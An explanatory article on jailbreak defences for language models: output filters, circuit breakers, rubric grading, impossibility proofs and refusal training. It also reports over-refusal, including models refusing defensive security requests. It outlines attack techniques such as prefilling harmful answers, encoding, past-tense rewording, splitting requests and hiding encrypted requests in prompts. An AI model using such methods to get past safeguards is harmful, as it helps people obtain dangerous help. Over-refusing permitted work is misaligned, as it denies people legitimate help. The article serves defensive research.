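# Defending Language Models by Targeting the Harm Instead of the Attack

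## Blocking known attacks and blocking the harm itself

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to withhold certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Some users get that help anyway by disguising their requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to withhold.

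Developers can defend against jailbreaks in two broad ways. They can collect examples of the ways jailbreaks disguise harmful requests and teach the model, or a separate filter, to recognise them. Or they can look for something that every successful jailbreak has in common, such as the dangerous answer it produces.

### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A chat model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a request x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

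P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on what came before it, including the model's own earlier words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model that has begun a harmful answer can therefore have difficulty stopping.

Before it picks a token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. This vector is the model's representation of the text at that point. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024 often used in this research, has 32 layers and representations of 4,096 numbers each. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but a small classifier given only the representations can detect many harmful answers as the model writes them.

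Safety training comes after the model has learned to continue text. In its common form, refusal training, people mark responses as safe or unsafe, and the developer adjusts the model to make safe ones more probable. After enough training, a plainly worded request for something forbidden makes the opening words of a refusal far more likely than those of an answer. But the training usually does not remove what the model learned about chemistry or software, and Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach the internal states behind a harmful answer.

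### Counting the attacks that work

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues measured it on two small open models with refusal training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked directly, 44.5% when the request came with a string of tokens optimised by a program, and 84.9% when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 57.8% even without an attack.

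Today's leading models do much better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks through. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. But attackers can try again. If every attempt were independent and had a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke through, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about one in four, succeeded at least once.

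Security could also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July 2026 the research organisation ran the same tests on four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

When a detector runs alongside the model, an attack has to fool both. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) therefore uses an "evasion" attack success rate, which is the ordinary rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. An attack that works on 40% of requests and evades the detector 10% of the time would score 4%. This calculation is accurate only if the detector catches successful attacks as often as failed ones, and an attacker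 who designs attacks against that detector will try to make the successful ones harder to catch.

### Covering the attacks or covering the outcomes

The set of possible attacks has no natural limit. *TERM* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against seven families of attack, including personas for the model to adopt, encoded instructions, other languages, and requests nested inside invented scenarios.

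A well-trained model refuses if someone asks it outright how to produce a nerve agent. The same person could put the question to a fictional character, encode it, translate it into a language that safety training barely covered, or bury it in a story. These requests may share almost no words, but the ones that work all produce a set of materials and steps that a chemist could follow.

An attack a, from the set of possible attacks A, succeeds exactly when the model's output M(a) is in H, the set of harmful outcomes. A pattern-based defence learns to recognise particular kinds of request or attack from a sample of A. It blocks the attacks in the sample and others that resemble them closely enough, but its developer cannot know how much of A remains unblocked. The alternative is to find an invariant of the harm, meaning a property that every harmful outcome shares, and test M(a) for it. This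 checks whether M(a) is in H, regardless of which attack produced it.

Evidence suggests that defenses against known attacks often fail against new ones. *DoubtProbe* (2026) observes that detectors trained on known attacks can lag behind new attacks or rely on accidental features of the old ones. Zou and colleagues tested a Mistral model whose developers had trained it against one automated attack. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% on a Mistral model that had only refusal training, but an attack from another family still succeeded 68.7% of the time on the first model. Sometimes developers fail to block even known attacks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

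Zou and colleagues make the plainest case for covering harmful outputs instead of attacks. They argue that a defence acting on the process behind harmful answers can generalise over all the inputs that might trigger it. Defenders then need to cover only "a well defined set of such outputs", without identifying the inputs. A further argument is that a model writes an answer in many steps and the attacker has to keep control through all of them, so every step gives the defender another chance to interrupt.

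H is also unlimited, because a recipe can be worded in endless ways. But attackers can change their disguises more freely than the content of the answer. A new disguise takes little effort and works as well as the last, while changing the content too much leaves them with nothing useful.

The argument assumes that the developer can specify H, the set of harmful outcomes, in advance, and that a test can detect whether an outcome belongs to H even when someone is trying to hide it. Zou and colleagues limit their claim on both points. They target content a model should never produce, and they study only single-turn conversations. Their system learned to recognise harm from examples, and it protected best against harms similar to those examples. A defence aimed at H can therefore still miss harms that its builders did not think to include.

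### Where a shared property might lie

Defenders have looked for what stays the same across attacks at several points between the request and its consequences. The defence paper *JPU (2026)* sorts defences into those that filter the model's input and output and those that change the model internally. This division is little help in telling whether a defence targets attacks or harm, since a filter can use either a list of known disguises or a description of dangerous answers.

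The earliest point at which a defence can target the harm is the meaning of the request. *DoubtProbe* starts from the observation that in many attacks which look different on the surface, the harmful purpose emerges only when one reads several parts of the prompt together. A defence that recovers this purpose can ignore the surface differences and act before the model has written anything. However, the paper acknowledges that some attacks distort interpretation itself, which this kind of defence depends on.

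Some defences act on the model's representations. Zou and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which interrupt the model when its representations match those of harmful output. They hold that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, the representation is an invariant in the full sense, but this is an empirical claim about how models work inside, and the definition of H does not guarantee it. The *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* defence uses representations to screen inputs, labelling each request benign or malicious. It learns only from harmless prompts and plainly malicious ones, with no real jailbreaks.

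Checking the model's answer is the most direct defense, because the answer is what does the damage. A classifier can do this without recognizing how the request worked, but it still has to recognize a harmful answer, and an attacker can ask the model to disguise it.

A defense can also act earlier, by removing the knowledge that a harmful answer draws on. This is attractive in principle because no disguised request can extract what a model does not have and cannot work out. The drawback is that much dangerous knowledge is also useful to honest chemists and security engineers.

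A person can cause harm by splitting a project into requests that are each innocent and combining the answers elsewhere. Only the combined effect belongs to H, so a defence has to follow many requests to find it.

### The precedent in computer security

Computer security faced the same choice two decades earlier. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum criticized "enumerating badness", the habit of listing every known threat and blocking what is on the list. A typical antivirus package at the time listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his machine. He thought it absurd to track the longer and faster-growing list. He proposed listing the good programs and letting nothing else run.

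That remedy does not carry over well to a chat assistant, whose harmless uses are as open-ended as the attacks on it. Vulnerability signatures are a closer precedent. Intrusion filters of the early 2000s commonly searched network traffic for strings of bytes taken from known exploits, and a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) could defeat them by rewriting its code as it spread. In *Shield*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) proposed filters that were "vulnerability-specific, exploit-generic", meaning that each filter described the flaw in the software rather than the particular code that exploited it. The filter for the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, looked for a message to port 1434 longer than the memory set aside to hold it. Any exploit of that flaw has to send an overlong message, whatever else the message contains.

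Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let P be a program, x an input, T(P, x) the sequence of instructions that P executes on x, and c a condition that marks unsafe execution, such as writing outside the allotted memory. The inputs that exploit the flaw form the set

L = { x : T(P, x) satisfies c }

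A vulnerability signature is defined by what an input causes, regardless of what the input looks like. The set of successful attacks on a language model, { a : M(a) is in H }, is defined the same way. In one worked example, a small function reserves four characters for a web address and copies the address in without checking its length, so any address of five or more characters overflows the space. A signature built from one captured exploit would match that exploit's particular letters, while the vulnerability signature counts characters. The analysis needs only one sample exploit to find the flaw.

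They also showed that such a signature involves a tradeoff between accuracy and checking time. A filter can err by missing exploits or by blocking harmless inputs. Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, implies that only a signature with the full power of a computer program can avoid both errors in general, and checking an input against such a signature may never finish. Brumley and colleagues chose to avoid false alarms and tolerate misses. Builders of chat models face a similar tradeoff between letting harmful answers through and over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. They have an advantage because they can let the model write its answer, which is finite, and inspect it before the user receives it, whereas the network filter had to judge an input without running the program.

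The findings in *Shield* are relevant to both premises of the argument from coverage. Wang and colleagues reviewed Microsoft's 49 security bulletins for 2003. All twelve flaws that a worm might have exploited were buffer overruns like Slammer's, and easy to describe. Flaws that attackers reached through scripts in a web page were hard to describe, because a filter would probably have to run the script to determine what it did. The filter also had to interpret every message exactly as the protected program would, or an attacker could exploit the difference. A weaker filter in front of a language model has the same problem whenever the model can decode a request that the filter cannot.

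AI developers are still borrowing from software security. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). But AI has no ready-made equivalent of the condition c. Brumley and colleagues could write of c, "we assume it is given", because arithmetic settles whether a program wrote outside its memory, whereas no such rule settles whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous. When Anthropic re-deployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, covers only harms that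 almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context.

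## Defining the harm precisely enough to test for it

To defend against harmful outcomes, a developer has to define which outputs are harmful and then enforce that definition whatever the attacker tries. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates these two tasks to see which one is failing. The true set of harmful outputs, H, is hard to write down, so a developer works with an approximation, Ĥ. If an attack gets the model to produce something in Ĥ, enforcement has failed. If the output belongs to H but not to Ĥ, the definition has failed, and perfect enforcement would not have prevented it.

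### Forbidding one word

Kim and colleagues defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained "purple" or "Purple", so Ĥ and H were the same set. They used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions containing the word, on subjects from sports to fairy tales, and kept 285 for testing. Without a defence, three small open models avoided the word on 10.9% to 15.1% of the questions.

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to prefer the answer without it. All three models then avoided the word on every ordinary test question. But when the researchers added strings of tokens that a program had optimised to make the models use the word, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. After further training on examples of these strings, the models avoided the word 100% of the time when tested with new strings optimised against the earlier models.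 With strings optimised against the retrained models, that fell to between 0% and 8.7%, though finding these strings took more search steps, 2,300 instead of 500 for one model. Retraining also made the models worse at avoiding the word in other settings. On French translations of the questions, where the word to avoid was "violet", one model avoided it 24.6% of the time, down from 99.6%.

Defences that work on the prompt did little better. They reworded each prompt, added examples of refusals, or rejected prompts made of improbable text. Against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, the models avoided the word between 0% and 37.5% of the time. The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models' weights, which users of a commercial chat assistant do not have.

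Searching the finished answer for the word enforces the rule perfectly, whatever the prompt contained, though the system may have to hold the answer back until the check is complete, or write a new one. Once a computer can apply the definition, checking the output is easy, whereas training a model to obey a definition or screening prompts for attempts to break it is hard even when the definition is one word. When the output is checked this way, most of the remaining risk comes from the definition.

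Even the rule for detecting "purple" had a small gap. The researchers got one of the retrained models to write the word with odd capital letters, which the rule counted as safe although any reader would recognise it.

### Judging harm without a simple rule

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. The purple rule is syntactic. Most rules about dangerous help are semantic, so a computer cannot apply them by searching for a string.

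Copyright is a partial exception. In *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark for attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) detect copied passages by comparing hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of the text. For everything else they use a list of harmful behaviours and a judge model. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and from that summary wrote 510 requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. The judge, a 13-billion-parameter language model, receives the request and the answer and classifies the attack as a success or a failure.

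The HarmBench judge counts an answer as a success if the model carried out the request or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard so that a weak model would not appear safe merely because it is incompetent. A HarmBench attack success rate therefore measures compliance rather than ability, and some of the answers it counts would be useless to a criminal. Zou and colleagues used this judge for the attack success rates given earlier and checked its verdicts by hand.

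A judge model only approximates H, and can do so poorly. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench judge to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers, including one that named Switzerland and the Netherlands as early destinations of Huguenot emigrants. The judge may have performed badly because it is meant to decide whether an answer fulfils a request already known to be harmful, whereas a live filter has to work without knowing whether the request is harmful.

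Judges also make mistakes on the material they are meant for. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers that four open models gave under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The labellers graded only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were hard cases and the result does not describe accuracy on ordinary traffic. Still, it casts doubt on some published attack success rates. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly yield at least one "success", even if the model never gives harmful help.

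A defence can also benefit from a flawed judge. Kim and colleagues used a toxicity benchmark's own automatic scorer as a filter. Measured toxicity fell from between 32% and 92.1% to zero for all five models they tested. Such a score only means that the filter and the benchmark share a definition of toxicity, including its mistakes.

### Grading the content of an answer

Anthropic's researchers use a stricter test, which asks how much of the forbidden information an answer contains. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first put each forbidden question to a model without safeguards. A language model then turns the answers into a rubric, a list of the key points they commonly contain, and another grades each suspected jailbreak against it. If s(y) is the score of an answer y, and s₀ is the average score of the unguarded model's answers to the same question, the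 answer counts as harmful when

s(y) ≥ ½ · s₀

In one example, an answer written in French earned six points out of twelve. The grader checks for the same facts in any language, so the score depends much more on the content than on the disguise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the half-score threshold for a later version of the system.

The threshold of one half is a choice, not based on chemistry or biology. For some automated tests, Sharma and colleagues required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, as long as at least two of the covered topics were harmful. The rubric also measures how closely an answer resembles an unguarded model's answers, rather than its accuracy. If that model omits a crucial step or gets it wrong, the rubric may too.

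Attackers found weaknesses in the grading. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to people who could break their system. The most successful participants mainly reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that collected points through volume. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the unguarded model's. They also report that the rubrics did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon, so scores could be too high or too low.

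A developer can write rubrics for ten or a hundred chosen questions, but a live system receives questions nobody has prepared for. Anthropic therefore trains its live classifiers on examples generated from written rules, then uses rubrics to test how well the classifiers work.

### When the harm depends on the reader

A rubric can establish that an answer contains certain facts, but those facts may have legitimate uses. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which a developer might use in security software and a criminal in ransomware. If the code is identical in both cases, whether it belongs in H depends on who receives it and what they intend, which cannot be determined from M(a) alone.

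HarmBench avoids the problem by filtering its list several times to remove behaviours that many people would want for good reasons. This makes the verdicts easier to justify, but a good score is little evidence of how a defence handles dual-use questions.

Some forbidden information is already easy to find, which also complicates defining harm. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for 20 requests from each of three datasets and found the wanted information for 55% and 50% of the requests in two older datasets, but for none of the HarmBench requests that come with detailed context. A model that answers a request from the older datasets may add little to what a reader could find in ten minutes. A definition based on subject matter doesn't distinguish such an answer from one that provides hard-to-find information.

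Circuit breakers do not settle dual-use cases either, since Zou and colleagues meant them only for content that a model should never produce. Even within that limit, they raised the rate at which models refused harmless requests in a sample of real conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama model and from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral model.

Defining Ĥ too broadly increases over-refusal. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then wrote a much longer description of permitted content and reset the thresholds, among other changes. With the improved methods, classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Classifiers covering chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 3,800 refusals per million conversations,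 with a larger increase on chemistry questions. Better classifiers can also reduce over-refusal without narrowing the definition. The 2026 system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of traffic.

### Can an output filter be complete?

Two groups of researchers have argued that even if a developer settled on a definition of harm, a filter could not enforce it completely.

Glukhov and colleagues first consider models that write software. A rule against malicious software is a rule about what a program does when it runs. Rice's theorem, which also limits vulnerability signatures, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it breaks such a rule. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

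Their second argument concerns filters that receive only the model's output. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one the user has in mind.
- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden for a reader who can decode it.

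Suppose the filter permits some, but not all, texts up to a given length. Take a permitted text p and a forbidden text q. Some reversible transformation g turns q into p, so the model could have produced p by encoding q. A user who knows g can recover q, so by the third assumption the filter should have forbidden p. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

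The proof is valid, but by its standard a filter would have to block even a weather report, because someone might have agreed to read it as a code. A practical filter can act on what is likely and block text that looks encoded. The attacker also needs a transformation that works without knowing the answer in advance, which rules out most of the transformations the proof allows.

The first assumption is a matter of degree. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without the attacks, but only 32.3% and 49% with them. This drop in accuracy protects the developer for now, but it may shrink as models improve. Glukhov and colleagues expected that a model able to run code could meet the assumption.

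Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The standard example asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q

and p and q are large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent and finish quickly. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r over and over, t times in sequence, and extra computers do not help.

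Ball and colleagues' first theorem shows a limit on prompt filters. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model that can run for t steps recovers the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The theorem proves that this works for at least one model, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof. They accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that security flaws that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts.

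The second theorem, about outputs, introduces a harmfulness oracle, a function that gives the true harm of any text and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. For any model M, there are another model M′ and an oracle such that the outputs of M′ are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

Only the oracle can find the harm in this construction. But the person who attempts a jailbreak has to be able to use the answer, so unless they hold a secret key, a capable filter can in principle read what they can read. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge, as it was with "purple". Their theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard for anyone to foresee, such as their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding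 certain customers.

Both arguments leave room for other defences. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result about encoded outputs does not cover a filter that also receives the prompt, which might contain the encoding instructions. They also did not study methods that read a model's internal representations. Ball and colleagues apply their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, but a company guarding its own model has that access. It could also run a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model, but that question has less force when the filter only has to recognise one narrow kind of harm.

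Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem and adding user monitoring and access controls to filters, partly to address harm divided among several requests. Access controls would also help with dual-use knowledge, because a developer who has verified that a user works in a chemistry laboratory has information that isn't in the text of the answer.

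## Refusal training and why it misses reworded requests

Besides using filters and access controls, developers usually train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests. This training needs no extra system running alongside the model, and it works well on requests that resemble the training examples.

### From example refusals to rewards

The developer starts by collecting forbidden and permitted requests and pairing each with a suitable response. For a request about how to break into someone's house, the response might begin "I cannot fulfill your request". Permitted requests get ordinary helpful answers, because without them the model would learn to refuse far too often.

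The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a program adjusts the model's weights to make these responses more probable. For a request x and a chosen response y, it reduces the loss

L = − log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the whole response. The loss reaches zero only if the model is certain of every token.

After that, people or another model judge different responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgments, then adjusts the chat model so that the responses it generates get higher predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model to favour the response judged better in each pair.

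On forbidden topics, which response counts as better depends on a verdict about the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional approach at OpenAI, where they work, as a binary decision. The model should comply fully with a safe request and refuse an unsafe one. In simplified form, the reward is

R(x, y) = 1 if x is forbidden and y refuses, or if x is permitted and y complies
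R(x, y) = 0 otherwise

The model therefore learns to sort requests into permitted and forbidden. Only the label on x ties the reward to what an answer would enable its reader to do. When a forbidden request is unlike anything in the training data, the model may treat it as permitted.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem using two requests for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, refused the request whose wording hinted at bad intent but fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

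Sorting requests by resemblance also causes over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people defending computer systems. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading activity logs, which share little vocabulary with attacks. Refused requests tended to be similar in meaning, so the models had apparently learned more than a list of suspicious words, but they had also learned to avoid some work that defenders need to do.

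### Gaps in coverage and conflicts between goals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early explanation of these failures, proposed two causes. One is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from text that is far larger in volume and more varied than its safety examples, and it picks up abilities that those examples don't cover, such as reading encoded text. If a harmful request depends on one of these abilities, the model may understand it well enough to answer without having learned to refuse it.

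The other cause is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way, so the rest of the model's training works against its safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, on 32 requests from the developers' safety testing and 317 others that both models refused when asked plainly. Attacks based on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' testing. The developers had already trained the models against these harms, but the training did not carry over to disguised versions of the requests.

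These results alone do not establish the two causes, because an attack can work for reasons its designer did not have in mind. A control experiment gives more direct evidence that competing objectives are one of the causes. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, it failed on every request.

They doubted that larger models would solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same objectives has the same conflict between them, and it gains new abilities that safety training must cover. They argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

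Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense defeated the refusals of many leading models. Training on examples of the rewording fixed that particular gap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and 394 reworded requests paired with refusals, then tested it on harmful requests it had not trained on. When refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, attack success fell to 24% and over-refusal rose only to 6%.

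A developer can repair a gap this way only after finding it, unless training on one kind of prompt also protects against others. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) offers a theory of when this happens. Under its assumptions, protection carries over to the extent that surface changes in the training prompts overlap with those in the test prompts. In the experiments, training models on trick questions designed to catch careless reasoning improved resistance to jailbreaks in most settings and made later safety training more effective, but it also increased over-refusal. Developers may not need examples of the exact attack, but the range of their examples still matters.

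### Safety training that changes only the first few words

As Zou and colleagues found, an attacker who supplies the first words of a harmful answer can often get the model to write the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this works so well. They compared chat models with the base models they came from, before safety training. Both received a harmful request x and the beginning of a harmful answer, and the researchers measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. At position k, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

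D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions. On 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, for both the Llama and the Gemma models. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat models predicted much as if they had never had safety training.

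A few tokens are enough to start a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to 96.1% of the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so the base model had already learned how a refusal continues.

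Neither stage of training discourages this shortcut. The fine-tuning data contains no responses that explain half a burglary and then refuse, because people who write example responses don't write them that way. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes responses the model writes itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where it might be penalized. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero, and the rest has probability one given that token. The whole answer then has probability zero, but an attacker who gets the model past the first token obtains all of it.

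Their remedy is to train on "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. k is zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, together with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness, and measured attack success rates before and after on the same 330 requests.

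| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's answers to ordinary instructions became only slightly worse. Judges preferred them to a reference model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Protection improved most against the attack that the examples imitate and least against the one that alters the request. The examples connect refusal to what the model has already written, which is closer to the harm, but they all still begin with a plainly harmful request.

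*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training can also affect later parts of the answer if the developer presents the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. However, the test answers were similar to the training data, so the result provides little evidence about reworded requests.

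### Reasoning from a written policy

A model with ordinary refusal training has to infer the developer's policy from labelled examples and apply it immediately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on the text of the policy itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer. The procedure has four steps:

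1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model safety-related requests together with the relevant policy, and record its chains of thought and answers. A judge model that has the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy when it sees only the request.
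4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the policy to score the responses.

No human has to write or label the answers. In one published example, OpenAI's o1 model received a request in a simple cipher, decoded it, recognised that the user wanted help evading the police, and refused under the policy. This approach is a promising response to mismatched generalisation, because a model that can decode a disguised request can also apply the policy to it.

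OpenAI reported that o1 combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. It also reported that o1 generalised strongly to situations unlike the training data, but gave no figures for this in its announcement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their rewording still worked on at least half of the test requests against two early o1 models, though many of the answers were less useful to an attacker.

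Later work on open models casts doubt on how much the reasoning contributes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four reasoning models with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's representations. They applied it to the first token of the chain of thought, before any visible reasoning. Given one request the model would go on to refuse and one it would answer, the probe correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

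Deciding early is not a problem when a request is obviously harmful or harmless, but later reasoning seldom changed the decision. Different continuations of the same first fifth of a chain of thought nearly always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual response to at most 30% of requests, and none of the four models showed a drop in both attack success and over-refusal.

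Ri and colleagues also tested six methods of training models to reason more safely. Most reduced one kind of error but increased the other. On Qwen3-8B, one method cut attack success from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult harmful requests, so these rates are not typical of everyday use, and much larger commercial models may behave differently.

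Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied a version of OpenAI's method to small open models, using chains of thought written by other, mostly larger models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. For many of the requests they failed on, more than half of the eight answers they gave when asked repeatedly were safe.

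The unsafe answers tended to have representations closer to those of the original model. Selecting from each set of eight the answer with representations least like the original model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, with some loss of accuracy on general tests. The training seems to have made the old behaviour less frequent without removing it. OpenAI's models learn from their own chains of thought, so they may have less of this problem.

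### Rewarding the safety of the answer

OpenAI's next change was to the reward itself. The safe-completion method that Yuan and colleagues describe, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, begins with fine-tuning much like that of deliberative alignment. But instead of choosing only between complying and refusing, the model can also give a limited answer that leaves out operational detail. When it does refuse, it learns to suggest a safer alternative. In reinforcement learning, each response then earns

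r = h · s

where s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, and h, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it barely helps. Suppose a detailed answer scores h = 0.9 and s = 0.2, while a general one scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The detailed answer earns 0.18 and the general one 0.6, so the model learns to hold back the dangerous details.

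OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The old version was based on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and the new one is based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is general.

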